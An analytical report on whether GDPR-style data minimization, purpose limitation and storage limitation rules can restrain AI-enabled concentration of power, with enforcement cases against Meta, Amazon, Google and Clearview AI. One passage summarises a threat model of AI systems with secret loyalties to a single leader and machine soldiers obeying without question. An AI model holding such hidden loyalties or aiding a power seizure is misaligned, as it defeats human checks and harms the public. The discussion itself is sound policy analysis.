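# Data minimization rules as a limit on AI-enabled concentration of power

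## What do data minimization rules require, and how could they limit power?

Data minimization is the legal duty to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. The best-known version is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. More than a hundred other privacy laws around the world contain a similar duty. It usually comes with two related duties. Purpose limitation requires organisations to collect data for a stated purpose and not reuse them for an incompatible one. Storage limitation requires them to delete or anonymise personal data once the data are no longer needed for that purpose. The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, uses "data minimization" as an umbrella term for all three duties, and "minimization rules" also covers all three here.

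Legislators wrote data minimization rules to protect privacy, but the rules may also help limit concentration of power, in which a few people can impose their will on the rest without effective checks. An organisation that wants to watch, sort or pressure a large population needs information about the people in it, and capable AI lets a small staff use far more of that information. If the law limits the records a state or company can hold, it might also limit how that state or company can use such AI against people.

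### The three duties in Article 5

The three duties are in Article 5(1), points (b), (c) and (e), of the GDPR, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). They apply to personal data, meaning information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified. This includes names, IP addresses, and a card number that always belongs to the same traveller.

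Under point (b), purpose limitation, an organisation must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, a guide first published in 2019, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain that a pizza service may ask for an address to deliver a pizza, but that "product development" is too vague a purpose. An organisation that wants to use old data for a new purpose must consider how closely that purpose relates to the old one, what people would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are and how the new use would affect the people concerned. Public-interest archiving, research and statistics automatically count as compatible, subject to safeguards.

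Point (c), the minimization rule itself, requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. *Principles of Data Protection*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, adds a practical test from the GDPR's preamble: an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. So the pizza service may not ask about religion, and no one may stockpile data just because they might be useful later.

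Point (e), storage limitation, forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. After that, the organisation can either erase the data or anonymise them. The rule is again looser for archiving, research and statistics, where data may be kept longer. Article 5(2) puts the burden on the organisation to demonstrate that it complies.

Under Article 5, how much data an organisation may hold, and for how long, depends on the purpose the organisation names. The article sets no fixed number of records or days. Whoever defines the purpose therefore has a good deal of influence over the limit.

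### A transit card put through the test

A passenger using London's Oyster card touches it to a reader at each end of a trip. The ticketing system records where and when the passenger uses the card, according to Transport for London's *Oyster card* privacy page, which the agency wrote under an older British law, the Data Protection Act 1998.

The operator's purpose is to charge the right fare, so it needs the stations where the passenger entered and left, and the time of day if fares vary with it. It does not need the passenger's name. Transport for London (TfL) lets people with prepaid credit travel on an unregistered card, though anyone who wants a monthly season ticket must register.

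A transit operator could in principle charge fares without sending journey data to a central database. The card could hold the balance and the point of entry, and the exit gate could calculate the fare. But then a passenger who disputes a charge from last month would have no record to support the claim. Refunds are a second legitimate purpose, and they justify a central record for as long as passengers can reasonably raise queries. Transport for London sets that period at eight weeks, after which it separates the journeys from the card.

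Denmark had the same kind of system but a very different retention period. EDRi's *Danish ticketing system a threat to privacy* (2016), an article from a European network of digital rights groups, reports that the company behind the Rejsekort, the national travel card, kept a record of every journey for five years, along with the citizen's ID number if the card was personalised. The company said that bookkeeping and money-laundering law required this. A law firm that the government brought in to investigate disagreed, concluding that the company needed the details only until the customer could no longer dispute the payment, which the firm suggested might be three years. Official bookkeeping guidelines contained a similar example, in which a telephone company has to keep its invoice totals for five years but not the records of individual calls. The Rejsekort company said it would follow the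 law firm's recommendations.

Five years is more than thirty times as long as eight weeks, for the same service and much the same purpose. The Danish data protection authority had earlier assessed the system and made no remark about the five years. Both examples predate the GDPR, but the European directive it replaced already contained the same principles, so the gap gives a fair idea of how loosely "necessary" can be interpreted when nobody objects.

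The Danish case also shows how an organisation can create its own need to process personal data. The Rejsekort's chip had weak security, so the company relied on analysing everyone's travel patterns to catch people who tampered with it. A more secure chip would arguably have been a less intrusive way to deal with tampering.

Courts can interpret data minimization rules more strictly than regulators do. The French rail company SNCF Connect required customers buying tickets online to state whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame", so that it could address them properly in its messages. In 2021, the French regulator rejected a complaint about this from the association Mousse. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), a press release on the judgment that followed, explains that if a company says it needs data to perform a contract, the data must be "objectively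 indispensable" to that contract. A greeting is not indispensable to a train journey, and SNCF Connect could use a neutral form of address. The company could still try to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, but only if it had told customers what those interests were, if it used no more data than they strictly required, and if the customers' own rights did not outweigh them.

A tribunal in New South Wales reached a similar conclusion about travel cards. The state's transport agency required people who registered for a concession card to supply personal information, according to The Register's *Transport for New South Wales told to stop tracking oldies, students* (2018). The tribunal, ruling at first instance under the state's privacy law, held that this went beyond what was "reasonably necessary" to provide public transport. It also rejected the agency's argument that the travel history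 belonged to the card rather than to the person carrying it.

An interior ministry might ask the operator for a list of everyone who got off near a demonstration. As an ordinary reuse of the data, this would fail the compatibility test because the purpose has no link to fares, no passenger would expect it, and the consequences could be severe. But requests from the authorities often follow a separate legal route. According to TfL's page, the law permits disclosure to the police to prevent or detect crime, and TfL considers each request case by case.

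### Consent, anonymisation, warrants and bans

Consent, the safeguard most people encounter, can provide a legal ground for using data under the GDPR, but it does not remove the other duties. An organization must still minimize and delete data after someone clicks "I agree", as Hoofnagle and colleagues point out. Amba Kak treats this as the most important feature of the rules in *The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, her July 2024 testimony to a US Senate committee for AI Now. People facing a very large company have little real choice, and they cannot foresee how their data will be used years later. The point applies with more force to a state, which can usually get anyone who needs a permit to sign a consent form.

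Anonymisation takes data outside the rules, because data that nobody can link to a person are not personal data. Anonymising data is harder than claiming to have done it. Denmark's Rejsekort "Anonymous" cards each had a unique number, and the company filed every journey under that number. TfL goes further when it cuts the link between journey and card, but even then the protection lasts only as long as nobody can use other clues to connect the journeys to a person.

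A warrant is a judge's permission for a particular search, and it governs who may look at data that already exist. Minimization applies earlier, by limiting which data are collected and kept about everyone, suspect or not. If Transport for London has minimized its data properly, then nine weeks after a trip neither a warrant nor an order from a government that has stopped seeking warrants can recover the passenger's journey from the ticketing system.

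A ban on a particular use of data applies no matter how necessary the data is. Legislators could, for example, forbid software that claims to read emotions from a voice. AI Now Institute has more confidence in such "bright-line rules", which it regards as the next generation of data minimization, than in the general principles of the GDPR. It calls those principles "woefully underenforced" and blames overburdened regulators and the vagueness of "necessary". If earning more from advertising counts as a legitimate purpose, nearly limitless collection might be necessary for it. A ban leaves a company less to argue about, but it covers only the uses that somebody thought of in advance, while Article 5 of the GDPR also covers practices invented after it was written.

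### Where the idea came from

Concern about power goes back to the origins of these rules. In the 1973 report *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare concluded that record-keeping systems could affect people far more easily than people could affect the systems, and that computers were widening the gap. It proposed five principles of "fair information practice". Nobody should run a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains, correct it, and stop the holder from reusing it for another purpose without their consent. Record holders should ensure that the data are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

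None of the five principles caps how much an organisation may collect. The closest is the one on reuse, an early form of purpose limitation that allows new uses with consent. The committee did see the danger of accumulation, though, and described public fears that someone would use the Social Security number to assemble dossiers from fragments in scattered systems. It said this was technically harder than most laymen realised, and in 1973 that difficulty itself gave people some protection.

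The Privacy Act of 1974 limited the personal information that U.S. federal agencies could hold. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, on the bill behind the act, describes a duty on agencies to hold only personal information that is "relevant and necessary" for a purpose set by statute, and the act as passed kept that test. A stricter provision, as summarised by the computer magazine Creative Computing (1976), bars agencies from collecting information about how people exercise their rights of speech, press, association and religion unless a law expressly authorises it. This helps protect political opposition, but a legislature can widen the exception.

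In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, issued a revised list of eight principles that included "collection limitation". This list became the basis for privacy laws in many countries, according to *Fair Information Practices*, an archived overview. Gellman (2025), in a history also titled *Fair Information Practices*, dates international agreement on the core principles to the late 1970s. The United States, however, applied the principles in earnest only to the federal government and credit reporting, according to Hoofnagle and colleagues, while Europe applied them to both government and business, first through a 1995 directive and then through the GDPR.

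### What AI surveillance needs

An organisation that wants to watch people with AI needs a model trained on many people's data, information about its targets, and the ability to act on the result.

In the transit card example, a model trained on millions of journeys might learn how union organisers typically travel during a week. To decide whether a particular passenger is an organiser, the operator has to give the model that passenger's journeys. The answer affects the passenger only when someone acts on it, for example by going to their home or blocking their card.

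Minimization rules most directly limit the data about the target. They also limit the data used to train the model, but a model keeps the general patterns it has learned even after the operator deletes the training records. The rules have no direct effect on the ability to act.

Some routes to concentrated power hardly involve personal data. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes one of them. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, above all soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do the work of those people, their refusal is no longer a check. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that are loyal to a single leader, secretly built-in loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems. A president whose robot soldiers obey without question does not need a file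 on any citizen to have them surround parliament, so no limit on personal data would prevent this.

Other routes to power depend heavily on personal data. To find opponents in a population, a ruler needs data that distinguishes them from everyone else. Coercion works better when the ruler knows about the target's debts, family or secrets. Persuasion requires personal data when a message plays on one voter's particular worries, but not when the same message is broadcast to everyone.

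The two kinds of route also overlap, because a leader with machine soldiers still has to decide whom to target. Without records that identify opponents, the leader can either leave them alone or attack whole districts indiscriminately, and some past rulers were content to attack indiscriminately. Minimization would make a machine army less precise, but the leader could still use it.

### The case in five premises

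The argument that minimization rules limit power, in its full form, goes like this:

1. Control of a population needs records.
2. AI removes the shortage of analysts, so records become the remaining limit.
3. The rules reduce records.
4. The rules hold against the powerful.
5. Deleted data stay out of reach of a later, worse government.

Premise 1 is true of selective control, where the ruler wants to punish critics and let everyone else keep working, but it is less true of rule by general terror or through informers who rely on memory instead of records.

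An officer who reads one file an hour gets through about 2,000 in a working year, so a police force would need 500 such officers to read one file a year on each resident of a city of a million people. The labor required used to protect most people most of the time, since nobody would spend an hour on them without a reason. A language model can read the same million files for the price of the computing, but it cannot read a file that does not exist. This illustrates premise 2, though the premise overstates things by calling records *the* remaining limit, because acting on a million conclusions still takes people or machines. A government with cameras and phone intercepts can also make new records faster than the old ones expire.

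Whether the rules reduce the records kept depends on who sets the purpose and who checks it, as the gap between eight weeks and five years suggests. AI Now judges that the GDPR's principles have not had the promised structural effect. Kak told the Senate committee that strong minimization would be "a powerful curb on the concentration of power" in the technology industry, but she wanted a law that went further than Article 5 of the GDPR. This binding federal law would combine minimization with individual data rights, impact assessments and protection against algorithmic discrimination, and could prohibit certain uses outright.

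Kak argued that the largest firms have an advantage because good data are scarce and these firms own the services where people produce them. Google, for example, can potentially train its models on data from Gmail, Google Drive and YouTube. A purpose limitation rule could stop a company from endlessly combining data that it gathered for separate reasons. Kak also argued that a strong mandate would have discouraged Microsoft from developing Recall, a feature that continuously takes screenshots of what a person does on a computer. These are an advocate's forecasts, and she offered no measurement of a market before and after such a rule. The mechanism is plausible, but Hoofnagle and colleagues expect the GDPR to favour companies that deal directly with consumers, as the biggest platforms do.

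Kak's argument is also about companies. She holds that too much economic power in too few hands harms democracy, but she does not claim that minimization would restrain a government. Premise 4 is weakest when applied to governments, because the GDPR does not cover national security, the police work under a separate directive that allows wider exceptions, and a government with a legislative majority can change the rules.

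The strongest examples in favor of minimization are cases where a later, worse government takes over existing data. When Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, Dutch municipalities kept thorough population registers that included each resident's religion. The occupiers used the registration system to identify and locate Jews, and about three quarters of the country's Jews did not survive the war. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry to destroy as many records as they could. The registers are only one of several reasons historians give for the Dutch death rate, which was far higher than that of Belgium or France. But the necessity test is meant to question entries like religion, since a municipality can keep track of who lives where without recording it.

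In a more recent example, Kak cites an investigation in *MIT Technology Review* about biometric data on Afghan citizens, held in American-managed databases, that fell into the hands of the Taliban. She uses the case to illustrate the danger of careless retention, on the principle that information "that's never collected in the first place cannot be breached". Her testimony does not identify anyone whom the Taliban traced through the databases, so it shows that they obtained the data but not that they used it. Minimization rules also might not have prevented the loss, because privacy laws tend to exempt military databases. Even where the rules apply, storage limitation removes only data that have outlived their purpose. If the databases were in daily use until the government fell, an administrator who followed the rule would have left them intact.

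A new regime can also collect again some of what an old one deleted. In January 1941 the occupiers of the Netherlands ordered Jews to register themselves, and nearly all did. A current address, a face or a fingerprint can be collected again because the person still has it. But new collection can't restore erased records of what people did in the past. A government that takes power could put a reader at every station gate, but if the operator really has erased last year's journeys, the new readers won't show who travelled to which meeting.

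## What has enforcement against companies achieved?

A company that keeps too much data breaches the Article 5 principles of the GDPR. Regulators can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can also order it to change a practice, stop using the data or erase them. These orders limit a company's power more than fines do, because a company that is only fined can keep its database and go on using it.

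### How a case runs

A case starts when someone complains or a regulator opens an inquiry on its own initiative. If the company has its European headquarters in an EU country, that country's regulator usually leads the case for the whole EU, which is why Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles Google, Meta and TikTok. The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the regulators in the other countries concerned. If they object and cannot reach a compromise with the lead regulator, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute. The company can then appeal to the national courts, which can pause the case to ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

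Enforcement takes years. The Data Protection Commission (2021) began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018, sent out its draft decision two years later and announced the result in September 2021. In between, other regulators objected that the draft was too lenient, and the board made the Irish regulator raise the fine to €225 million. The case concerned what WhatsApp told people about its use of their data, not how much data it held.

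### Few large fines are for holding too much

In its second report on the GDPR, published in 2024, the European Commission counted more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion. Ireland accounted for about €2.8 billion of that. But only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine, according to an analysis of the board's statistics cited by PPC Land, a news site about digital advertising. The figure probably makes enforcement look weaker than it is, since many complaints are minor and some end when the company gives the person what they asked for.

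It is hard to tell how many of the fines punished a company for collecting too much data or keeping it too long. A widely used public database of GDPR fines, run by the law firm CMS, puts minimization and storage limitation in one category with the other general principles. The two largest Irish fines, €1.2 billion against Meta and €530 million against TikTok, were for sending Europeans' data to the United States and China, respectively. Ireland did cite minimization when it fined TikTok €345 million in 2023, but it objected to TikTok making children's accounts public by default, which TikTok could fix by changing a setting without deleting any data.

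Minimization is more often the main ground in small workplace cases. Baker McKenzie's *Data minimization* (2024) describes several decisions in which the French regulator, the CNIL, penalised employers for tracking staff continuously by satellite or filming them at their desks all day. The CNIL held that employees must normally be able to switch off location tracking during breaks, and that preventing accidents did not justify constant filming. It decided these cases under a simplified procedure that caps fines at €20,000.

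### Schrems v Meta

The most important court ruling on data minimization came from a private lawsuit. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, sued Meta in Vienna in 2014 over Facebook's use of his data. Facebook's records on a user can go back to 2004 and include what the user entered, what other people posted about the user, and what Meta's tracking tools collected on other websites and apps. Meta used all of it to target advertising.

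The lower Austrian courts accepted this. According to the Austrian Supreme Court (2025), the appeal court reasoned that Facebook users let the company use their data instead of paying money, that this business model was neither immoral nor unusual, and that using the data was therefore "necessary" to perform the contract. By that reasoning, a company could make almost any data collection necessary by writing it into its terms of use.

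In *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data minimization forbids a platform to target advertising by combining and analysing all the personal data it obtains, with no time limit and no distinction between kinds of data. The court also held that Schrems's remark about his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion did not entitle Meta to choose his advertisements by analysing other data about his sexual orientation collected from outside websites.

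Schrems is honorary chairman of noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group. noyb's *CJEU* (2024) stresses that the limit applies even to users who have agreed to personalised advertising. Schrems's lawyer predicted that Meta could use "only a small part" of its data pool for advertising. This may be optimistic, because the judgment sets no maximum period and the court left the details to national courts. A platform that dropped data after ten years and left out one sensitive category would have a time limit and would distinguish between kinds of data, and it is not clear that a national court would require more. According to the German broadcaster DW, Meta responded that it takes privacy very seriously and that users have "a wide range of settings and tools" for managing their information.

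The case went back to the Supreme Court in Vienna, which gave its final ruling in December 2025. It ordered Meta to stop using Schrems's data for personalised advertising, to stop using data about his visits to other websites without his specific consent, and to give him a full account of the data it held on him, including where they came from and who received them. According to noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025), the court made the advertising order because Meta never had a legal basis for using his data in this way, which is a separate requirement from minimization. In its statement, as quoted in AFP's *Austria rules against Meta in marathon online privacy case* (2025), the court likewise treated consent as the deciding issue.

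The orders apply only to Schrems's data. He spent eleven years getting them, with three rounds at the Austrian Supreme Court and two at the Court of Justice. He received €500 in damages, while legal costs passed €200,000 by noyb's count. Few people would start such a case on their own, although other users can now cite the result.

German courts have begun to award money on similar grounds. Gesetze Bayern's *Ansprüche bei Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten durch Plattformen und Drittanbieter-Tools nach DSGVO* (2025), an entry in Bavaria's official law database, summarises an appeal ruling that third-party tracking tools breached data minimization when they processed data without a sufficiently limited purpose or consent. The court considered €250 appropriate for the user's loss of control and recognised a right to have unlawfully processed data erased. Another ruling in the database, Gesetze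 Bayern (2025), found that "unfiltered" processing of data from outside a platform was a breach, and the court allowed a further appeal. An award of €250 is negligible for a large platform, but a million such awards would total €250 million. If the higher courts uphold these rulings, mass claims could threaten data pools more than regulators have.

### A tenants' archive and a warehouse

Deutsche Wohnen, one of Germany's largest landlords, kept tenants' records in an archive that had no way to delete them. The archive held pay slips, bank statements, tax records and health insurance data, some of them years old and no longer needed for the tenancy. The Berlin regulator inspected the archive in 2017 and told the company to change it. When inspectors returned in 2019, the company had still not cleaned up the records, and the regulator fined it €14.5 million.

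The litigation that followed was mainly about whom a regulator may fine, rather than about the archive. A Berlin court threw out the fine in 2021 because the regulator had not identified a responsible individual, which German law seemed to require. A higher court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2023 that a regulator can fine a company directly, but only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The case then returned to the German courts, which, more than four years after the penalty, still had to decide whether the landlord must pay for keeping the pay slips.

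The fine against Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's French warehouses, bears more directly on power, because the company used data about its workers to put pressure on them. The workers carried scanners that recorded what they did with each parcel. One indicator flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. Others recorded scanner pauses of one to ten minutes, and of ten minutes or more. Amazon kept the resulting statistics on every worker, including temporary staff, for 31 days.

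In December 2023 the CNIL fined the company €32 million. The regulator accepted that managers need live data to run a warehouse and help workers in difficulty. But it found that weekly totals were enough to plan shifts and assess performance, so managers did not need a month of detailed figures on each person. It also objected to measuring interruptions so precisely that workers might have to justify every break. Amazon disputed the findings and took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

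In both cases the regulators examined specific records and asked what each was for. This requires inspectors who visit the premises and understand the software. Because the review is so specific, a finding about one company's archive or scanners gives other companies only a rough idea of what they may keep.

### Google's location records

In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million and gave it six months to comply. The case concerned data more obviously useful to anyone who wants to watch a population. Google's Location History mapped where a person had carried their phone, and Web & App Activity recorded searches and browsing, including location. The regulator had opened its own inquiry, as Google's lead authority, more than six and a half years earlier, after complaints from consumer groups in several countries (Data Protection Commission, 2020).

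Most of the findings were about lawfulness, fairness and transparency, but the regulator also found that Google had broken the rules on retention in both features, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google hit with €403 million GDPR fine over location tracking*. Deputy Commissioner Graham Doyle said that keeping the data "for longer than necessary" had aggravated people's loss of control over it. The case is therefore one of the most prominent to rest at least partly on storage limitation. The regulator did not publish its full decision immediately, as Duball notes in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*, and the announcement did not state what retention period would have been acceptable.

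The inquiry covered Google's conduct from May 2018 to February 2020. Google describes its practices from that period as "historical policies that have since been updated" and dates the changes from 2019 onwards (Associated Press, *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations*, 2026). If that is right, the order may not require much more of the company. The inquiry and the complaints behind it may have encouraged Google to make those changes, but other pressures were building at the same time, and the case offers no way to separate their effects. The €403 million fine was modest, equal to roughly ten hours of revenue for Google's parent, Alphabet, which took in about $400 billion in 2025.

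### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, is the hardest test of whether European rules can limit a private surveillance database. Its software searches public websites and copies every picture in which it detects a face. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers describing its geometry, which the company stores with the picture, its web link and details such as the page title and sometimes the location. A customer who uploads a photograph of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person and links to the pages where they appeared.

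Police have found this useful. PPC Land reports that the Indiana State Police identified a gunman within 20 minutes from a bystander's video. He had no driving licence and no arrest record as an adult, so he was not in any government database. The same search would work on a photograph of demonstrators, few of whom would be in a police database either.

Clearview's approach is hard to defend under the GDPR. The company collects data on everyone, with no reason to be interested in any particular person, and keeps it indefinitely, according to complaints that privacy groups filed in 2021. It has no European headquarters, so no lead authority could act for all the others. Privacy International, a British campaign group, and its partners had to complain to five regulators separately. Details of the decisions below come from Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* and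 from PPC Land.

| Country | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million fine and order to delete |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million fine and order to delete |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million fine and order to delete |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million fine and order to delete; €5.2 million more in May 2023 for not complying |
| Austria | May 2023 | Processing unlawful; order to delete the complainant's data, no fine |
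| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million fine, with further penalties of up to about €5 million |

Much of this rested on Clearview's lack of any legal basis for using the pictures, but the Italian regulator also found breaches of purpose limitation and storage limitation. The rules worked on paper, since all six regulators that looked at the database concluded that it was unlawful.

Clearview ignored the EU decisions. noyb puts the EU fines at roughly €100 million and says that the company never challenged them, while the authorities found no way to enforce them. Clearview has no known assets in the EU to seize, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. France's CNIL had threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay and added €5.2 million, equal to 52 days, but this only increased the debt that Clearview was not paying.

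By Clearview's own count, its database meanwhile grew from more than 3 billion facial images in 2021 to more than 60 billion by October 2025. These worldwide figures don't show how many of the images are of Europeans, but they give no sign that the deletion orders slowed that growth.

Regulators have more leverage over Clearview's customers than over Clearview itself. The Dutch authority declared the use of its service illegal and warned that Dutch organisations using it could expect heavy fines. Such warnings may well keep European organisations from using the product, but they do not help Europeans whose faces are looked up by American agencies.

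#### The British case

Britain is the only place in Europe where Clearview challenged a fine in court. It argued that the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had no jurisdiction over an American company whose customers were foreign police forces and governments. A tribunal agreed in October 2023 and quashed the fine.

In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the tribunal found that Clearview's processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, which brings a foreign company under British data protection law even if it serves foreign governments. The tribunal interpreted "monitoring" broadly enough to include fully automated collection. It did not decide whether the fine and the deletion order were justified, and sent that question back to the lower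 tribunal, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*.

Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) takes its account of the grounds from a summary by Privacy International, which is supporting the regulator. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour and that its processing relates to monitoring by its customers. It also argues that, even if its customers monitor people, work for foreign states is outside British data protection law. If the court accepted this last argument, a private company could build a database of the British population for other governments to search, and the British regulator could do nothing about it. No judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

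Burt reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026) that Clearview also told the court an order to delete data could end its business. A £7.5 million fine would be unlikely to do that. Photographs taken from the web aren't labelled with where the person lives, so to remove UK residents reliably, Clearview might have to investigate everyone in its database or delete far more than the order requires. If regulators could enforce such an order, it would limit the company's power, which is presumably why Clearview contests it so hard.

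#### Criminal law and the company's position in late 2026

In October 2025 noyb tried another approach and filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI with Austrian prosecutors. The GDPR allows countries to add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for certain violations. According to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), the company's executives could face personal liability, including jail. They would have to consider that risk before travelling to Europe, even if the company has no assets there to seize. The Dutch authority had already said in 2024 that it would look into fining the managers personally. But a complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate, and it has no effect on the database unless they act.

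Clearview still works for the US government. IBTimes UK's *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions* (2026) reports that in December 2026 more than two dozen House Democrats questioned twelve technology suppliers to the Department of Homeland Security, including Clearview, about their contracts and their safeguards for personal data. Clearview's product may also soon become more powerful. Kimery's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (2026) describes a prototype that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's background and associates, where an investigator once had to open the links and piece together who the person was. Such a tool would make the company's old pictures more valuable without any new collection.

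### Stricter rules in American states

Illinois has had more success against Clearview than any European country. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a person's face geometry, and to destroy the data within a fixed time. It also lets individuals sue. In 2022 Clearview settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people in the database a claim to 23% of the company's value, a stake then estimated at about $52 million. Clearview could not ignore an American court, but the 2022 settlement left it free to serve federal agencies and police outside Illinois, the customers that matter most for state power.

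Newer state laws limit collection itself. The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, passed in 2024, allows companies to collect only data that is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product or service the consumer requested. Companies may collect sensitive data, such as health, religion, immigration status, biometrics and precise location, only when it is "strictly necessary", and they may not sell it even with consent.

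Under the GDPR, the company states its purpose for collecting data, but under Maryland's law the customer's request determines that purpose. Someone who downloads a weather app has asked for a forecast, so the company can use their location to find the right forecast but has no good argument for keeping a history of their movements. However, Maryland's law exempts state agencies, and its list of sensitive data omits political opinions, which get special protection under the GDPR.

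The act has applied to companies' handling of data only since April 2026. The state's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per violation, but until April 2027 may first give a company 60 days to fix the violation. Individuals cannot sue under the act. It will take some years of cases to learn how narrowly "strictly necessary" is interpreted.

California has a longer record. Its privacy law requires collection, use and retention to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose, and Baker McKenzie notes that this applies even when a consumer has consented to a new use. California's privacy agency announced in April 2024 that it would enforce the requirement, and in March 2025 it fined Honda $632,500, in part because the carmaker demanded too much personal information from people who wanted to opt out of the sale of their data. A few months later the state's attorney general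 settled with Healthline, a health website, for $1.55 million. Healthline had shared the titles of articles people read with advertisers, including titles that suggested the reader had a particular illness. The attorney general treated this as a breach of purpose limitation. Both penalties would be small for a large technology company, but the Healthline case did target a flow of data that could reveal a person's diagnosis.

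### Do companies now hold less data?

Individual cases are a poor guide to the total effect, because most companies never face one and some comply out of caution. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez-Hernández, Dean Li and colleagues, measures the effect more directly, using seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. It compares European firms with similar American firms before and after the GDPR took effect, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than this comparison predicted. The paper estimates that the GDPR had the same effect on firms as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

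A 26% reduction is large for a law with so few fines, which suggests that ordinary compliance has achieved more than punishment. However, the reduction is relative to the American trend, so European firms may still have increased their storage. If American firms had doubled theirs from 100 to 200 units, European firms starting from the same level would have grown to 148. The study also measures only the volume of data, and the provider's records do not show what the files contained. A firm could free a lot of space by deleting old video and duplicate logs but still keep a short list of customers' names, addresses and religions. Cloud providers' customers are also mostly ordinary businesses, whereas the largest data holders, such as Google and Meta, run their own data centres.

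In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used data from an intermediary that tracks consumers across many travel websites to compare what it could observe in countries covered by the GDPR and elsewhere. Once European websites had to ask for consent, the intermediary saw 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer, by about 8% on one measure.

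The paper attributes this to a change in how privacy-conscious people avoided tracking. Before the GDPR, they deleted their cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. Each deletion made the same person look like a new visitor with a short history, which cluttered the data. After the GDPR, they could refuse tracking and not appear in the data at all. The people who remained had longer and cleaner histories, and advertisers paid more on average to reach them. This was mainly an effect of asking for consent, so it can't be credited to minimization, and the evidence comes from one industry in the months around May 2018.

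The intermediary used a machine learning system to predict whether a consumer would make a purchase. The most relevant result for concerns about AI is that these predictions did not get significantly worse after the GDPR, even though the intermediary could no longer observe one consumer in eight. Refusing consent kept those who refused from being tracked, but it did little to weaken the system's predictions about everyone else.

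## Do the rules bind police and intelligence agencies?

The GDPR does not cover national security or criminal investigations, but a separate EU directive covers the police, and human rights law covers both police and intelligence agencies. Courts have used the directive and human rights law to limit what governments do, but a government that loses in court can often change the law, which a company cannot do.

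### What the GDPR leaves out

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the GDPR excludes it. An intelligence service that taps a cable with its own equipment is bound only by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. If the state instead orders a telephone company to keep customers' data, EU privacy law applies, because the company is handling the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed this in 2020, rejecting several governments' argument that EU privacy law did not cover national security measures.

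Tax offices, public hospitals and most other public bodies do fall under the GDPR. Article 23 lets a national or EU law restrict people's rights against these bodies, such as the right to see their own file, for reasons that include public security, tax collection and public health. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. It can also limit the principles in Article 5, which include data minimization, but only where they correspond to those rights. A government therefore can't use Article 23 to abolish data minimization outright.

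The Law Enforcement Directive, which the EU passed together with the GDPR in 2016, governs how police use personal data. Its rules on purpose limitation and storage limitation are close to the GDPR's, but its minimization rule is looser, requiring only that data be "not excessive" for their purpose. Police may reuse data from one case in another if the law authorises it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. They must distinguish suspects from victims, witnesses and other people, but only "as far as possible". *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency on practice in all member states, found problems with how well police understand and follow these rules, with the resources of their data protection officers, and with outside supervision.

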